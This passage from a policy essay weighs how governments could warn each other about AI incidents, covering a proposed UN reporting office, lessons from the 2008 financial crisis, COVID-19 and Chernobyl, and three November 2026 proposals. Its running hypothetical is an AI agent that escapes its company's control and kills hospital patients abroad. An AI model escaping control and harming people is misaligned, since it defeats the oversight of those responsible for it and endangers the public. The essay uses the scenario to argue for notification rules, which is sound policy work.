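Somebody would also have to collect the evidence and have the right to ask governments about it. No international body has the powers for AI that WHO has over unofficial reports. Global Biz Outlook's *The World Is Not Ready for an AI Emergency*, a short opinion piece, proposes a central role for the United Nations (UN), with 24-hour national contact points and rules for acting when officials only suspect that AI is involved. A UN office would need technical staff to tell a real signal from a rumour. It could borrow the scale used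 to track attacks on hospitals and health workers, which labels reports as rumour, possible, probable or confirmed.

With such an office, B could report an unusually fast intruder on day two. The office could then ask every country with advanced AI companies whether it knew of an escaped agent, and require an answer within 24 hours. A's government could still lie, but a false denial would be much more dangerous than silence, because if the truth came out later, A would have made a false statement to every member country.

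By itself, a duty to notify gives an honest official a useful but weak legal argument against a nervous minister. The duty becomes much stronger when someone else can detect the incident and demand a reply, and when countries that report can expect help and restraint from the others.

### Would a crisis make governments cooperate?

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that governments will agree to much in ordinary times. They argue that a crisis could change this, because leaders have to decide quickly, opponents find it harder to block a deal, and doing nothing starts to look worse than cooperating.

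The paper takes the financial crisis of 2007–08 as its best example. Banks failed in all the major economies at once, so every government wanted a solution. Regulators understood how the losses spread. Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 group of large economies already existed, and officials had emergency powers that let them act without long negotiations. New rules on bank capital followed, along with the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system. The paper derives its conditions for success from this case: shared harm, a clear cause, existing institutions and an authority that others accept.

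COVID-19 is its counterexample. The pandemic harmed everyone, but governments fought over its origin, politicians attacked the experts, and WHO was too weak to coordinate governments. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that the pandemic produced few lasting international mechanisms. That is a bit harsh, since countries did amend the International Health Regulations and adopt a Pandemic Agreement, though the paper is right that many important commitments are missing from the agreement or not binding.

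Three case studies, chosen in hindsight, can't establish that these conditions are necessary. Chernobyl, which the paper also counts as a success, doesn't fit them well. The harm was very uneven and everyone knew whose reactor had exploded, yet a treaty followed in five months. Perhaps the cause mattered more than the distribution of harm. The treaty also required very little, which may have helped. After a disaster, governments can probably agree to warn each other long before they agree on inspections or limits.

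An AI crisis could easily lead governments to blame each other, as they did over COVID-19. If an American company's AI agent killed patients in Chinese hospitals, Beijing would have good reason to blame Washington and would probably suspect that the deaths were not an accident. Nobody could settle the question quickly, because the best evidence would be in the company's logs. Public blame would also give the next government with an escaped agent more reason to hide it. Governments would probably be more willing to cooperate after a failure at AI providers that many countries depend on, since they would all want the same repair. But the United States and China mostly rely on their own providers, so such a failure might not harm both.

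Countries like B also have reason to be wary of waiting for a crisis, because the governments that write AI rules in a hurry will probably be the ones with AI companies. Poorer countries suffered from the financial crisis too, but had little say in the rules that followed.

The paper recommends drafting agreements in advance and keeping them ready. The United States led the drafting of a plan to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, years before it was agreed in 2016. When the politics changed, governments had a text to work from. A short treaty on AI incident notification would be a good candidate for drafting in advance, because much of it could be adapted from the nuclear convention and the Health Regulations.

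Governments also don't have to wait for a catastrophe. The paper appeared in March 2026, and the United States and China agreed on their incident channel that September, although no catastrophe had occurred. The summer's break-ins may have helped bring about the agreement, but there is no proof that they did.

### The proposals of 2026

Three multilateral proposals from November 2026 deal with warnings about AI, and all of them require less than the two older treaties.

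| Proposal | Who is behind it | What it would require on incidents | Deadline for a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, 9 November | Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies | Shared alerts about serious incidents | None |
| UN framework, 23 November | Secretary-General António Guterres | Not yet specified; independent oversight of AI risks | None; Guterres wants the framework itself within a year |
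| Manchester Compact, 30 November | Britain, through its G20 presidency in 2027 | Disclosure of risks and incidents, with independent checks | None so far |

The Paris Call is the only one with signatories. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which could send an alert without waiting for their government. Stanciuc reported that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. The signatories promised outside testing only "where appropriate". In the hospital case, the call would help if the company in A had signed it and counted the break-in as serious. But it doesn't give B a right to ask questions, and a signatory that kept quiet would risk little more than criticism.

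Guterres's proposal could achieve the most but is the least developed. Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026) describes it as a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. The overseers would fill the largest gap in AI notification if they could collect unofficial reports and demand answers, but B would learn nothing in time if they could only publish an annual assessment. One year is very short for a UN negotiation. The nuclear convention took only five months, but it was a narrow treaty, negotiated just after radiation had fallen on much of Europe.

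Britain's plan lies somewhere between the two. *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) lists human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use as subjects for the Manchester Compact. The G20 includes the United States and China, and it has dealt with a global crisis before. But its declarations aren't legally binding, and President Trump rejected global AI rules less than two weeks before Britain announced the plan. Countries outside the G20 would also need some way to receive the warnings.

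A few extra sentences would do the most good in the compact's section on disclosure. Governments could promise to pass on a warning within 24 hours of first suspecting that an AI system has harmed another country, and to answer within a day when a foreign CERT asks whether one of their companies has lost control of an AI agent. They could also agree not to ban a country's AI products merely for reporting an incident. Even a government that dislikes global rules might accept these terms, because none of them would require it to reveal model weights or admit inspectors.
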